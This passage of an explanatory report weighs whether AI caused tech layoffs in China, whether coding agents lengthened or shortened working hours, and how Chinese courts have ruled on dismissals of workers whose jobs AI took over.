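American studies have the same difficulty. Revelio found that entry-level openings in fields exposed to AI, such as auditing and data analysis, had fallen by 40% since 2023. But *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found little sign of a separate AI-driven decline in job postings.

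### Citi's 70 million jobs

The 70 million Chinese jobs at high risk that IANS mentioned in July are an estimate by the bank Citi, equal to 9.6% of China's roughly 725 million workers. This estimate also measures exposure.

Citi's *AI Transition* (April 2026) estimates that AI could affect about 31% of Chinese jobs and that around 9.6% are at risk of displacement. It describes the effects on the labour market as "largely potential rather than realized". Citi's survey of 1,800 people found that formal use of AI at work was still limited.

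That survey was mainly about consumer chatbots, so it is weak evidence about programmers whose companies had ordered them to use agents. But it shows that Citi itself did not think AI had already taken anywhere near 70 million jobs.

People may use AI for far fewer tasks than it could handle, even in programming. In March 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI could in theory handle 94% of computing and mathematical tasks but that people used it for only 33%, according to an AI-generated digest of Caixin's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026). Legal limits and the need for people to check the results explained part of the gap. It has probably narrowed since then because agents have improved.

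### Falling revenue and a weak economy

Some large Chinese tech firms, including Alibaba, were already shrinking in 2022, about three years before Tencent added an agent to CodeBuddy. Translation software and chatbots may have led to some job losses by the end of 2024, but coding agents can't have caused the decline up to then.

The earlier cuts show that these companies were willing to lay off tens of thousands of people for ordinary commercial reasons. That doesn't settle what caused later cuts, but it means that a 2026 date alone isn't evidence that AI caused a layoff.

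Baidu had a strong commercial reason to cut staff in late 2025. Asia Times reported that its advertising revenue fell 18% in the third quarter, to 15.3 billion yuan. That was about 3.4 billion yuan less than a year earlier. Revenue from its AI-related businesses, such as cloud services and robotaxis, grew 21% to 9.3 billion yuan, but the increase offset less than half of the drop in advertising. The layoffs started within two months of the end of that quarter, and some of the deepest reported cuts were in departments outside the core business.

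AI may have contributed indirectly. Someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to use a search engine or click on an advertisement. If that reduced Baidu's revenue, AI helped cause the layoffs without doing any of the dismissed workers' jobs. But the number of monthly users of Baidu's app rose by 1%, so people had not simply abandoned it. A weak economy would also lead companies to spend less on advertising.

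Lenovo's closure of its software teams in December 2025 is even less convincing as a case of AI replacing workers. The division was selling more servers but had just made an operating loss of about $118 million, its third half-year loss in a row. A columnist for Sina Finance wrote that Lenovo was centralising its research, expanding its centre in Bangalore and cutting its more expensive Chinese software teams. The work may therefore have moved to engineers in India rather than to AI.

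AI did play some part in Lenovo's plans. The same columnist thought the company was moving resources from basic software into AI infrastructure and liquid cooling. If so, the layoffs were partly the result of AI spending taking money from another budget. Asia Times called AI "a key driver" of job cuts at China's big platforms, but financial reasons better explain the two layoffs it described in most detail.

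The rest of the economy was weak too. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the recovery people expected after the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022 never fully arrived. Employment growth at listed Chinese companies slowed from 6.4% in 2021 to 1% in 2024 and 1.9% in 2025, according to figures from Aletheia Capital in The Wire China. Almost half of these companies cut staff in 2025. The carmaker BYD alone cut 100,000 jobs.

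Leah Fahy, an economist at Capital Economics, told The Wire China that the labour market's weakness so far had less to do with AI than with China's growing dependence on exports. Factories need fewer workers for each yuan of output than the rest of the economy does, so growth led by exports creates fewer jobs. Vincent Chan of Aletheia thought AI had not yet contributed to the weak labour market of the past year or two, and that the market would get worse once AI did.

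However, an effect confined to tech could easily be too small to see in nationwide figures. If 200,000 people in software and IT services had lost their jobs to AI, they would be about 2.5% of the industry's workers but less than 0.03% of the national workforce.

The slump and AI can also combine to cause layoffs. Sangdan Baimu and Tang found that many workers blamed falling revenue and the slowdown first, with AI giving struggling companies a way to maintain output with fewer people. Suppose a company with 100 programmers would cut 10 in a slump without AI, but cuts 25 because the rest can use agents. In good times, it would have kept all 100 and released more features. AI then accounts for 15 of the 25 lost jobs, but only because there was a slump. Many of the 2026 layoffs probably happened this way, so employees and economists can disagree about the cause even when both have the facts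 right.

### Why Chinese firms had less reason to cut

American firms were much more open about AI layoffs. Jack Dorsey's fintech company Block dismissed more than 4,000 people in February 2026, nearly half its staff, and Dorsey said AI tools had changed what it meant to run a company. Meta later cut 8,000 jobs. The Wire China found no similar wave of large layoffs in China.

In April 2026 Alex Lu, the founder of LSY Consulting, told CNBC that Chinese firms did not have to cut jobs as aggressively as American ones because their labour costs were lower. CNBC's report, as summarised by the Vietnamese site Index.vn, put the average pay of an algorithm engineer in China at 20,035 yuan a month, or about $35,000 a year. A mid-level software engineer in the United States might earn $300,000.

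The difference in pay matters a lot when a company decides whether AI is worth the money. Liu Hao, the back-end engineer who gave his agent hundreds of tasks, ran up a token bill of more than 10,000 yuan a month. That is half the pay of the average algorithm engineer in China, so the agent would have to save half of such an engineer's time to cover its cost. The same bill is about 6% of the American salary. His use was unusually heavy, but a smaller bill would also take up a much larger share of the Chinese salary than of the American one.

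Lu also said that Chinese firms generally use less business software than American ones, which gives AI less to connect to. Tina Zhou, who runs Boomfluence.ai, said that engineers in China typically handle a wider range of work, so AI has more trouble replacing them entirely. These are the opinions of two business people. Lu's remark that OpenClaw was mainly for individuals also appears to conflict with Liu's account of an employer that ordered staff to use it.

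Companies also have a political reason to avoid cutting jobs. The government aims to keep urban unemployment at or below about 5.5%, and local officials are accountable for their own regions. Late in 2025 the authorities told tech companies to avoid layoffs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Wire China. The fintech manager told Reuters that private companies would have to "make room for some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs. An industry representative told Lawfare that Meituan had limited its use of self-driving delivery vehicles because of government pressure to protect its couriers.

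Low wages reduce the incentive to replace anyone, but pressure from officials mainly discourages layoffs that people will notice, and a company can respond by laying people off quietly. The two countries therefore probably differ less in actual layoffs than in announced ones.

The CNBC report, at least as Index.vn summarised it, also attributed a fall of more than 30% in Alibaba's workforce to the company's AI strategy, though most of the fall came from selling shops. The report's other main examples were Tencent, where staff numbers had risen modestly, and Huawei, whose research workforce had grown from about 113,000 to 114,000. Both fit Lu's argument better than Alibaba.

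### Fei Zhaojun's two weeks

Fei Zhaojun and about 160 colleagues were laid off two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could replace coders. This looks like the clearest case of programmers losing their jobs to AI. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), which carries the full Associated Press story, calls this "an increasingly common scenario" but does not say how common.

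The conversation shows that Fei's boss was thinking about replacing programmers with AI shortly before the layoff. Most reports of AI layoffs lack even that much evidence. According to Fei, his bosses also believed AI was close to good enough.

That belief could have caused the layoff even if it was wrong. The music platforms that dismissed their contractors seem to have made this mistake, since full-time staff ended up doing the work. An employer's confidence in AI, even when it leads to layoffs, isn't evidence that AI can do the job.

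The two weeks are weak evidence that AI caused the layoff. A company would struggle to test AI on the work of 160 people, choose whom to dismiss and prepare their severance in that time, so it had probably begun planning the layoff before Fei's boss asked the question. The boss may have been checking whether the remaining staff could cope, deciding which programmers to keep, or looking to justify cuts the company needed to make anyway.

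The story doesn't name the employer, so nobody can check its revenue or AI spending. It also omits the size of the workforce and how many of the 160 were programmers. If the company had 200 employees, losing 160 would suggest a failing business or a closed product, but at a company of 5,000 it could be a response to higher productivity. Fei was also 40, and the industry is known for shedding people over 35.

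AI probably influenced the decision, given what his bosses believed, but the case doesn't show whether AI replaced the programmers. The company's output over the following months would be better evidence. If the remaining engineers released as many features as before with the help of AI agents, the agents had made up for much of the lost labour. If the company dropped products or hired cheaper programmers, the layoffs were closer to ordinary cost-cutting.

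## Did AI tools shorten the working week?

AI tools probably did not shorten the working week at Chinese tech firms, although the data are too thin to be sure. Official average hours hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, and tech workers mostly describe days that became longer or more intense. This evidence does not fit the sequence implied by the phrase "from 996 to AI replacement", in which overwork ended and job losses followed. Nobody seems to have published a survey of Chinese programmers' hours before and after their companies adopted coding agents.

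### If a tool halves the work

The hours each person works depend on the number of tasks, the time each task takes and the number of people:

hours per person = (tasks × hours per task) / people

A faster tool reduces the hours per task. Whether anyone goes home earlier depends on what the employer does about the other two numbers.

Suppose a team of ten completes 100 tasks a week and each task takes six hours. Each person works 60 hours, about the same as a 996 week excluding meal breaks. Then a coding agent cuts the time per task to three hours.

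| What the employer does | People | Tasks a week | Hours per task | Hours per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the agent | 10 | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| Keeps the same staff and workload | 10 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| Cuts the team to five | 5 | 100 | 3 | 60 |
| Doubles the targets | 10 | 200 | 3 | 60 |
| Cuts the team to seven and raises targets by 40% | 7 | 140 | 3 | 60 |
| Doubles the targets, but the agent saves only a third of the time | 10 | 200 | 4 | 80 |

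The working week gets shorter only if the employer keeps both the headcount and the workload the same. If the employer cuts the team to five, half the programmers lose their jobs and the rest still work 996, so replacement and overwork happen together. The last row shows what can happen when managers overestimate the tool. Few teams could keep up 80 hours a week, so most would probably miss some targets or check the code less carefully.

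黄小邪 (2026) reports in *程序员正在集体“自费上班”* that Li Shijing, an AI architect at a data company in Guangdong, estimated that a project would take a month and a half. Her supervisor gave her three weeks because she had AI to help. If AI halved the work, her hours would stay the same. If it saved only a third, she would have to fit four weeks' work into three, and a 40-hour week would become about 53 hours. Her company had also replaced unlimited use of an AI coding tool with an allowance of 200 yuan a month, so she was paying for extra tokens herself.

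### What the official average can show

Employees of Chinese enterprises worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in October 2026 (果, 2026, *国家统计局：10月份国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优 就业形势总体稳定*), down from 48.6 in December 2025, just before OpenClaw became popular (Camarillo, 2026, *China Jobless Rate Unchanged at 5.1%*).

Hours vary with the season, so comparing the same month in different years is safer. The average working week fell by 24 minutes in two years, from 48.6 hours in June 2024, according to CEIC's *China Average Working Hours per Week*, to 48.2 in June 2026, according to Trading Economics' *China Jobless Rate Rises More than Expected* (2026). The average in October 2026 was still 1.4 hours above the median for June 2017 to June 2024. The highest monthly average since the start of 2022 was 49.1 hours, in January 2025, according to Eulerpool's *China Average Weekly Hours*.

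These figures cover factories, shops and offices, so they can't show what happened to programmers' hours. If software staff made up 2% of employees and each worked five fewer hours a week, the national average would fall by only six minutes. The average also combines jobs with very different hours. The labour economist Zeng Xiangquan told DW (2026) that ride-hailing drivers and food couriers often work to the point of exhaustion, while employees of electricity and gas monopolies rarely work excessive hours.

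There is much less evidence for tech companies. In *What Do Internet Companies' Work Hours Reveal?*, Java Captain describes a May 2025 ranking based on hours users submitted to a salary comparison website. The drone maker DJI came first, ahead of firms that had usually led the list, such as the shopping company Pinduoduo. People who feel overworked may be more likely to submit their hours, and the website counts every 996 schedule as 65 hours regardless of actual hours worked. There does not appear to be a 2026 edition, which would matter most here.

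### Sending staff home in 2025

From 27 February 2025, DJI required employees to leave by 9 pm, and its Shanghai office turned off the lights, according to TechNode's *DJI implements mandatory 9 pm off-duty policy to tackle excessive overtime culture* (2025). Core research and development teams had often worked past 11 pm. *Companies take actions against excessive overtime* (Cheng, 2025) describes posts in which employees wrote that human resources managers patrolled the building to get people to leave.

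The home appliance maker Midea told staff to leave by 6:20 pm, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Its rival Haier came out against "formalistic" overtime, in which people stay late to be seen.

DJI's 9 pm limit is less generous than it sounds, since a 996 day also ends at 9 pm. Java Captain writes that a member of DJI's technical staff put the new working day at 8 to 9.5 hours, excluding long lunch and dinner breaks, which comes to 40 to 47.5 hours over five days. Still, an engineer who used to stay until 11 every weekday would spend ten fewer hours a week at work.

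It isn't clear whether these rules lasted. None of the three companies seems to have published its hours since, and the early press coverage had no systematic follow-up. DJI's first place in the 2025 ranking doesn't show that its policy failed, because users submitted hours over about a year, most of it before the limit.

AI is also an unlikely reason for the changes. DJI gave no public explanation. Some employees thought it wanted to attract talent, and analysts pointed to the European Union's ban on products made with forced labour, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DJI, Midea Cut Back on Long Working Hours*. DJI may also have wanted to save money, as it had already stopped paying for late-night taxis and closed its gyms. In an action plan, the State Council told local authorities to supervise illegally long hours more strictly, but Cheng notes that the plan came out after the companies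 had begun relaxing their schedules. The companies also acted before Tencent added an agent to its own coding tool in April 2025.

The internet companies had tried similar limits in 2021. According to KrASIA's *“996” no more?*, staff at LightSpeed, one of Tencent's game studios, had to leave by 6 pm on Wednesdays and 9 pm on other weekdays, and ByteDance introduced a 10 am to 7 pm working day. More recently, labour bureaus have become less willing to approve flexible-hours schemes, although the law has not changed, as *When flexibility turns costly* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) explains. An employer that loses approval faces higher overtime bills, which gives it a reason unrelated to AI to shorten hours.

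### Where the saved time went

Richard Liu of JD.com has predicted that AI will allow people to work four days a week. A July 2026 commentary, 凤凰网科技's *AI戳破了打工人“减负”幻想，反倒催生职场内卷*, quotes this prediction but describes bosses who used to allow three days for a proposal and now expect it in one, because everyone has AI. Li Meng, the laid-off visual designer, likewise found employers asking for ten-day projects to be finished in five.

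Some staff have more work because their employers dismissed other people. Sangdan Baimu and Tang report that full-time employees took over the work at the music streaming platforms that dismissed their contractors. These employees now screen songs quickly by traffic data and tags, and niche artists have more trouble getting onto the home page. The extra load has made the employees' work worse, though it may not have lengthened their hours. Zhu Zijian, an illustrator, told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that one person doing the work of three had become normal in his industry.

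Shi Jian, a product manager in the technology department of a traditional company in Shanghai, has the same assigned workload as before because his company plans it a year ahead, but he now leaves work later. His boss's standards have risen, and he spends the time AI saves on extra tasks and on trying out new ideas, which a count of his assigned projects would not include.

AI can also add work directly. Li Zhao, who works in product operations at an e-commerce company in Hangzhou, had to show in her weekly reports how AI had made her more efficient. She once asked it to draft a price-change notice, and it made up a lot of the figures. She told 金玙璠 and colleagues that a ten-minute job took her half an hour (*打工人，开始“表演”AI提效*, 2026).

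*用了AI，大厂牛马更累更卷了* (桃晏昭, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 42% of regular AI users said it saved them at least eight hours a week. If Chinese employees had taken that time off, a typical 48-hour week would have fallen to 40 hours. The article says managers responded by demanding faster delivery and more use of AI. But the survey relies on people's own estimates, and eight hours saved on some tasks do not necessarily leave eight hours free at the end of the week.

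In these accounts, enthusiasts worked the longest days. Liu Hao, the back-end engineer with more than 600 parallel tasks, spent over 16 hours a day at his computer and had not had a weekend off in three months. Sun reports that Zhou Mo, who leads a small team at a short-video company, went from working 10 hours a day to 16 within a week of setting up his agents and was sleeping four hours a night by the third week.

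Sixteen hours a day for seven days would be 112 hours a week, far beyond 996. However, Liu's tasks covered his daily life as well as his job, so some of that time was a hobby. He also wasn't typical, and when he gave a talk at work about his methods, colleagues mocked him as a "lobster cult leader". Nobody seems to have ordered either man to work like this, though both feared being left behind.

These accounts show that AI has intensified some jobs, but they can't show how many. They all come from articles about pressure at work, which tend to feature people under pressure, and someone whose AI agent finishes the day's work early has good reason not to tell a reporter or a boss.

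### Hours at the AI companies

At least one leading Chinese AI company claims to avoid long hours. "We generally don't work overtime," DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told staff, as quoted in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026). Liang said that research needs a relaxed environment and that the company does very few things. Employees have no performance targets, and he wants assigned work to take up no more than half of their time.

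This is a founder's description of his own company, without any attendance records. The unassigned half is also time for research of the employee's choosing, so it isn't necessarily time off. If Liang is right, DeepSeek's hours resulted from keeping its list of tasks short, which fits the calculation above. He did not credit AI tools for them.

There are no comparable figures for other Chinese AI start-ups, or for the teams that build models at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. DeepSeek may well be an exception.

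### Studies of AI and working time

The most detailed study of AI coding tools and working time covers a single software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company is anonymous, and nothing in the paper suggests it is Chinese. It sells software to other businesses and paid for AI tools with no token limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months.

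The developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's work before and after. They compared these changes with those of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over the same months, to account for anything that affected everyone, such as holidays or the new target. This is better than simply comparing AI users with non-users, because the early adopters were already much more productive. But the company did not assign the tools at random, so developers might have started using AI around the time they decided to work harder.

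Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold increase, less than the full doubling. Working time rose slightly too:

| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |

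The time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day also grew by about 40 minutes. Together with the extra active day, that would add roughly 15 hours a month, or three to four a week. This estimate is probably too high because the researchers measured time from records of code changes and reviews. Someone who submits twice as many changes will appear active more often even if they work the same hours. Extra days explain at most about a fifth of the rise in output, and the rest came from doing more each day.

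This is close to the example in which the employer doubles the targets. Developers produced about twice as much, and there is no sign in the evidence that their hours fell. Some of the pressure moved to code review, where pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%.

An eight-month study at a 200-person American technology company helps explain how this happens. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley observed staff at work and held more than 40 interviews. Ye told Counts in a university interview that employees took on tasks that others used to do, sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, and kept several AI processes running at once. Often nobody had asked them to. The researchers did not report how many hours this added.

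In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025 and found that AI reduced recent users' working time by 3.8%, which would be about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time workers saved had almost no correlation with the change in their output (0.008), and Suh and Oh concluded that people mainly took the saving as leisure at work.

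The Korean survey does not necessarily contradict the results from the software company. It excluded breaks and idle time from working hours, so a person could work less and still go home at the usual time. It also covered all occupations, and in most of them managers don't count pull requests. Workers can probably keep the time they save if their boss doesn't notice it, but it would be difficult to hide at a firm that ranks staff by their use of AI.

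*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, before coding agents existed, and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Moving into a highly exposed job was associated with 3.5 extra hours of work a week, according to Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the Extended Workday* (2025). Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI makes an hour of work more valuable, helps employers monitor staff and weakens workers' bargaining position.

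The closest Chinese study is about factory robots. *工业机器人的应用如何影响劳动时长？* (邹艳君 et al., 2025) combines national household survey data from 2010 to 2018 with the density of industrial robots in each region. More robots made workers more likely to do overtime, partly because they feared being replaced, and the effect was stronger for people whose jobs were easier to automate. Programmers who fear for their jobs might react similarly, but production-line robots are a poor proxy for coding agents.

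Chinese tech firms could check whether AI tools shortened their own employees' working week. Their code systems record when engineers submit changes, and Tencent's coding tool already gives managers data on each employee's AI use. By combining these data with attendance records, firms could repeat the software company study in China and measure hours more accurately. So far no firm has published such a comparison.

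## Can a Chinese employer dismiss someone because AI can do the job?

Chinese courts and arbitrators have so far ruled that an employer can't dismiss someone solely because AI can do the job. Between December 2025 and November 2026, local authorities published four disputes in which a company had dismissed someone after AI or another automated system took over their work, and the company lost each time. But these rulings do not bind other courts, and employers can still cut staff in other ways, for example by negotiating departures or letting contracts expire.

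### The permitted grounds

A Chinese employer needs a reason recognised by the Labour Contract Law to end a worker's employment, unless the worker agrees to leave or the contract runs out. China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) gives the text in English. Article 39 deals mainly with misconduct. Article 40 covers three situations in which the worker has done nothing wrong: long illness, incompetence that persists after training or a change of post, and a "major change in objective circumstances". In all three, the employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

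The companies in the AI cases relied on the "major change" ground for dismissal. It requires an employer to show that the circumstances behind the contract changed, that the change made the contract impossible to perform, and that the two sides tried and failed to agree on new terms. Suppose a factory moves from Guangzhou to Chengdu. A machinist can no longer do her job at the old site, so the company offers her the same job at the new one. If she refuses and they can't agree on anything else, the company can lawfully dismiss her. If it never discusses new terms with her, the dismissal is unlawful even though the factory has moved.

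Employers could cite incompetence more often to justify dismissals as they make AI tools compulsory. A company might claim that an engineer who can't work with coding agents can't do the job. Before dismissing the engineer, it would have to train them or move them to another post, and then show that they still couldn't do the work. A low ranking for token use would be weak evidence of that.

### Layoffs of 20 people or more

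Article 41 has separate rules for a company that needs to cut at least 20 people, or fewer if they make up at least 10% of its staff. The permitted reasons include serious business difficulties and major technological innovation. A company that gives technological innovation as its reason must first try changing employees' contracts, and can lay off only those it still doesn't need.

It must also explain the situation to the union or the whole workforce 30 days in advance, listen to their opinions, and report its plan to the local labour department. It does not need the department's approval. The English translation uses "submit", which is ambiguous, but the Chinese text in CECC's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (from a US government commission on China) uses *baogao*, which means "report". But reporting the plan alerts officials who want to keep unemployment down,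 so a company that wants to avoid attention has a reason not to use this route.

The company must prioritize keeping people with long or open-ended contracts, and sole earners who support a child or an elderly relative. If it recruits again within six months, it must notify the people it laid off and prefer them over equally suitable applicants. This would complicate a plan to replace mid-level coders with cheaper ones.

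### N and 2N

Statutory severance, known as N, is one month's average pay for each year of service. A final partial year counts as a full year if it is six months or longer, and as half a year if it is shorter. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes 2N.

For example, a programmer has worked at a company for six years and four months and earned an average of 20,000 yuan a month over the past year.

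| Outcome | Calculation | Yuan |
|---|---|---:|
| N | 6.5 × 20,000 | 130,000 |
| Lawful dismissal without notice | N + 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Unlawful dismissal (2N) | 2 × 130,000 | 260,000 |

High earners get less severance relative to their pay. If someone earns more than three times the average local wage, their severance is calculated as if they earned exactly three times that average, and no more than 12 years of service count. In a city where the average is 12,000 yuan a month, the cap would be 36,000. An engineer on 80,000 a month with the same length of service would get 234,000 yuan as N and 468,000 as 2N. Even the larger sum is less than six months of their salary.

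A worker can also demand the job back instead of 2N. If the contract can no longer continue, the employer pays 2N.

### Beijing: the map-data collector

A worker surnamed Liu joined a Beijing technology company on 1 July 2009 and collected map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department. It dismissed him late that year, citing a major change in circumstances.

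The city's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as an arbitration decision, and most press coverage described it that way. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, the company also challenged the decision in court and lost twice. ChinaTalk put the award at 791,815 yuan. It is large mainly because he had worked there for 15 and a half years. For that length of service, 2N is 31 months' pay, which implies that he earned about 25,500 yuan a month.

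### Hangzhou: the man who checked the AI

Zhou joined a Hangzhou company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He matched users' questions with AI models and filtered out answers that were illegal or violated privacy. In early 2025 the company proposed moving him to a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month because the models could now do this checking. He refused, and the company dismissed him.

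Zhou won at arbitration. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in the district court and again on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day. After more than a year of dispute, Zhou told China Youth Daily (*以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗*, 2026) that he still couldn't understand why the company had ended his contract. He was 35, the age at which tech workers expect to have trouble finding another job.

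Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that the court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan for unlawful dismissal "and related losses". But eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that the company had already offered him 311,695 yuan. It is unclear whether the award replaced that offer or was added to it. If it replaced the offer, Zhou won his case but ended up with less money than the company had offered.

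At 25,000 yuan a month, 2N (two months' pay per year of service) for less than three years' service would be at most 150,000 yuan. The 260,000 yuan award must therefore have included something else, or his average pay was much higher than his basic salary. Neither account settles which, and other workers in his position shouldn't expect the same amount.

### Guangzhou: the designer

Wei had worked as a graphic designer at a Guangzhou technology company for over three years when the company reorganised. It abolished his post, arguing that AI could do the work, and created new posts for "full-project" designers. The company and Wei discussed severance but didn't agree, and it then dismissed him. It paid him about 41,000 yuan, of which 33,000 was severance and 8,000 was pay in place of notice.

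A district court ordered the company to pay about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the order. The total, about 76,000 yuan, is close to 2N plus the notice pay. The company told the court it had orally offered Wei one of the new design jobs, but it had no evidence of the offer, according to *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌*, 赵青's (2026) report for Southern Metropolis Daily.

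The intermediate court made the case public in June 2026. Sixth Tone had already mentioned a 2024 Guangzhou ruling in favour of a graphic designer replaced by Midjourney and another AI program. That ruling could well be an earlier stage of the same dispute, so it may not be a separate win for workers.

### Yantai: the latest ruling

In November 2026 a court in Yantai, Shandong province, published a similar case. Kang had been a cashier in a company's finance department since 2015. In September 2024 the company said that it would abolish the post because of its new intelligent finance system, and that Kang was unsuited to any of its vacancies. It then dismissed Kang and paid severance. *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), from the local news site 水母网, reports that the court awarded Kang a further 78,000 yuan.

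The court examined the company's claim about automation more closely than courts in the other cases appear to have done, based on accounts of those cases. The company submitted contracts and board decisions, which showed how it had decided to change its business but did not prove that the new system had made the post unnecessary. Other people in the finance department were still at work, and the company's own union had objected to the dismissal in writing.

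No employer seems to have won a published case of this kind, but that doesn't mean employers always lose. Courts and labour bureaus choose which disputes to publish, often to warn employers, and a company with a strong case may settle or win without anyone reporting it. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, began seeing disputes over layoffs linked to new technology in early 2025, so there are probably many more than four such disputes.

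### Why the employers lost

The main argument against the employers was that adopting AI was their own decision. Guidelines that Beijing's high court and arbitration commission issued in 2024 define a major change as something neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract. Zhang (2025), in *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal*, gives natural disasters and relocations caused by policy changes as examples. The arbitrators decided that the map company had chosen to upgrade its technology to compete and was passing an ordinary business risk on to its employee.

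The Hangzhou judge, Shi Guoqiang, likewise concluded that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. In Guangzhou, Judge Chen Shiyuan wrote that "employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees", as quoted in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*.

The same reasoning would apply to a company that merged two departments or bought ordinary accounting software, so an employer gains little by leaving AI out of the dismissal letter and calling the change a restructuring. Zhou's company cited restructuring and lower staffing needs. According to Sixth Tone, he learned only during arbitration that AI was the underlying reason.

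#### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Qi Bin, a partner at the law firm Shanghai Pacific Legal, told Zhang that neither employers nor employees could have foreseen AI's effects on jobs when they signed their contracts. This objection is serious in the Beijing case, because hardly anyone hiring a map-data collector in 2009 would have predicted that AI would do the work 15 years later.

Whether the change was foreseeable depends on how precisely the employer had to predict it. The employer couldn't have foreseen the particular AI system, but any mapping company should expect the way it makes maps to change. The arbitrators took this broader view, which seems reasonable, because otherwise almost every new machine would count as unforeseeable. An employer that signs a contract in 2026 can hardly claim that AI was unforeseeable.

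#### When the employer has no real choice

A company may also have to adopt AI to survive. If a translation agency's competitors use AI to halve their prices, the agency must replace some of its translators or go bankrupt. Calling that choice voluntary seems a little artificial. However, companies face pressure from competitors all the time, and the law already allows those in serious difficulty to lay people off, at least if they need to cut enough of them.

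Judge Chen did not rule out all dismissals over AI. She said courts can't treat all AI replacement alike and should ask whether, in the particular industry and job, it has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The employer would also have to show that the original work had permanently disappeared and that training or a transfer couldn't solve the problem. Wei's employer failed this test because it still needed designers. An employer whose only client stopped buying human work might have a better chance.

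#### A technological change under the wrong article

Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, makes a stronger argument for the workers, based on the wording of the statute. Major technological innovation appears in Article 41, on large layoffs, but not in Article 40. He told Workers' Daily that replacing people with AI is essentially technological innovation and therefore doesn't count as a major change in objective circumstances (周倩, 2026, *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？*).

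This explains the rulings without guessing what people could have predicted in 2009. But it also means that a company can lawfully cite AI as a reason for layoffs if it cuts enough people. A company with 1,000 employees couldn't cite AI to dismiss one designer, but could potentially cite it to dismiss 20. That looks odd, although the larger layoff comes with consultation, reporting and rehiring duties that a single dismissal lacks.

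Few employers seem to have tried this. Yu says the standard is unclear, the procedure is strict and the cost is high. Fei Zhaojun's employer laid off about 160 people, well above the threshold, but he doesn't say which legal ground it used.

#### No employer consulted properly

All four companies also failed to negotiate properly over a new job.

| Case | Worker's job | Company's mistake |
|---|---|---|
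| Beijing | Map-data collector | Could not prove that it had discussed new terms |
| Hangzhou | AI quality supervisor | Offered a job with a 40% pay cut |
| Guangzhou | Graphic designer | Could prove talks only about severance |
| Yantai | Finance cashier | Judged the worker unsuitable before the talks and refused to pursue a transfer |

These mistakes made the cases easy to decide. A harder case would involve a company that offered training and a comparable job at the same pay, kept records, and dismissed the worker only after they refused both. The company would still lose under the Beijing arbitrators' reasoning, because adopting AI was its own choice, but it would have a better chance under Judge Chen's test. Liu and Hu, in *Termination of employment contract under changes of circumstances*, note that regions, and tribunals within the same region, differ on what counts as a major change.

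### What the rulings leave open

Like the ten overtime disputes of 2021, the Hangzhou ruling is a "typical case", which guides other courts without binding them, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called the ruling a significant precedent, but it is not a precedent in the English or American legal sense.

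A typical case's influence also depends on who publishes it. When the labour ministry and the Supreme People's Court jointly issue typical cases, they ask arbitrators and courts nationwide to refer to them, as in a 2025 notice that Inner Mongolia's labour department passed on. City-level bodies published the four AI cases. A Beijing-based lawyer told ChinaTalk that the map-data case would serve as a reference locally and might influence arbitration elsewhere, especially in the north. A court in Chengdu, for example, could still rule differently.

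The rulings also don't prevent a company from giving the work to AI. The company can retrain the worker or offer them another job on fair terms. CGTN reports that the Hangzhou courts recommended training people for more skilled work before considering a sideways move, and paying for extra costs such as a longer commute. A 40% pay cut was too much, but no court has said whether 10% would be acceptable.

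A company can also negotiate an exit. If it proposes that an employee leave and the employee agrees, the company owes N and needs no other reason. The programmer in the example above might accept 180,000 yuan, 30,000 more than a lawful dismissal would pay and 80,000 less than 2N.

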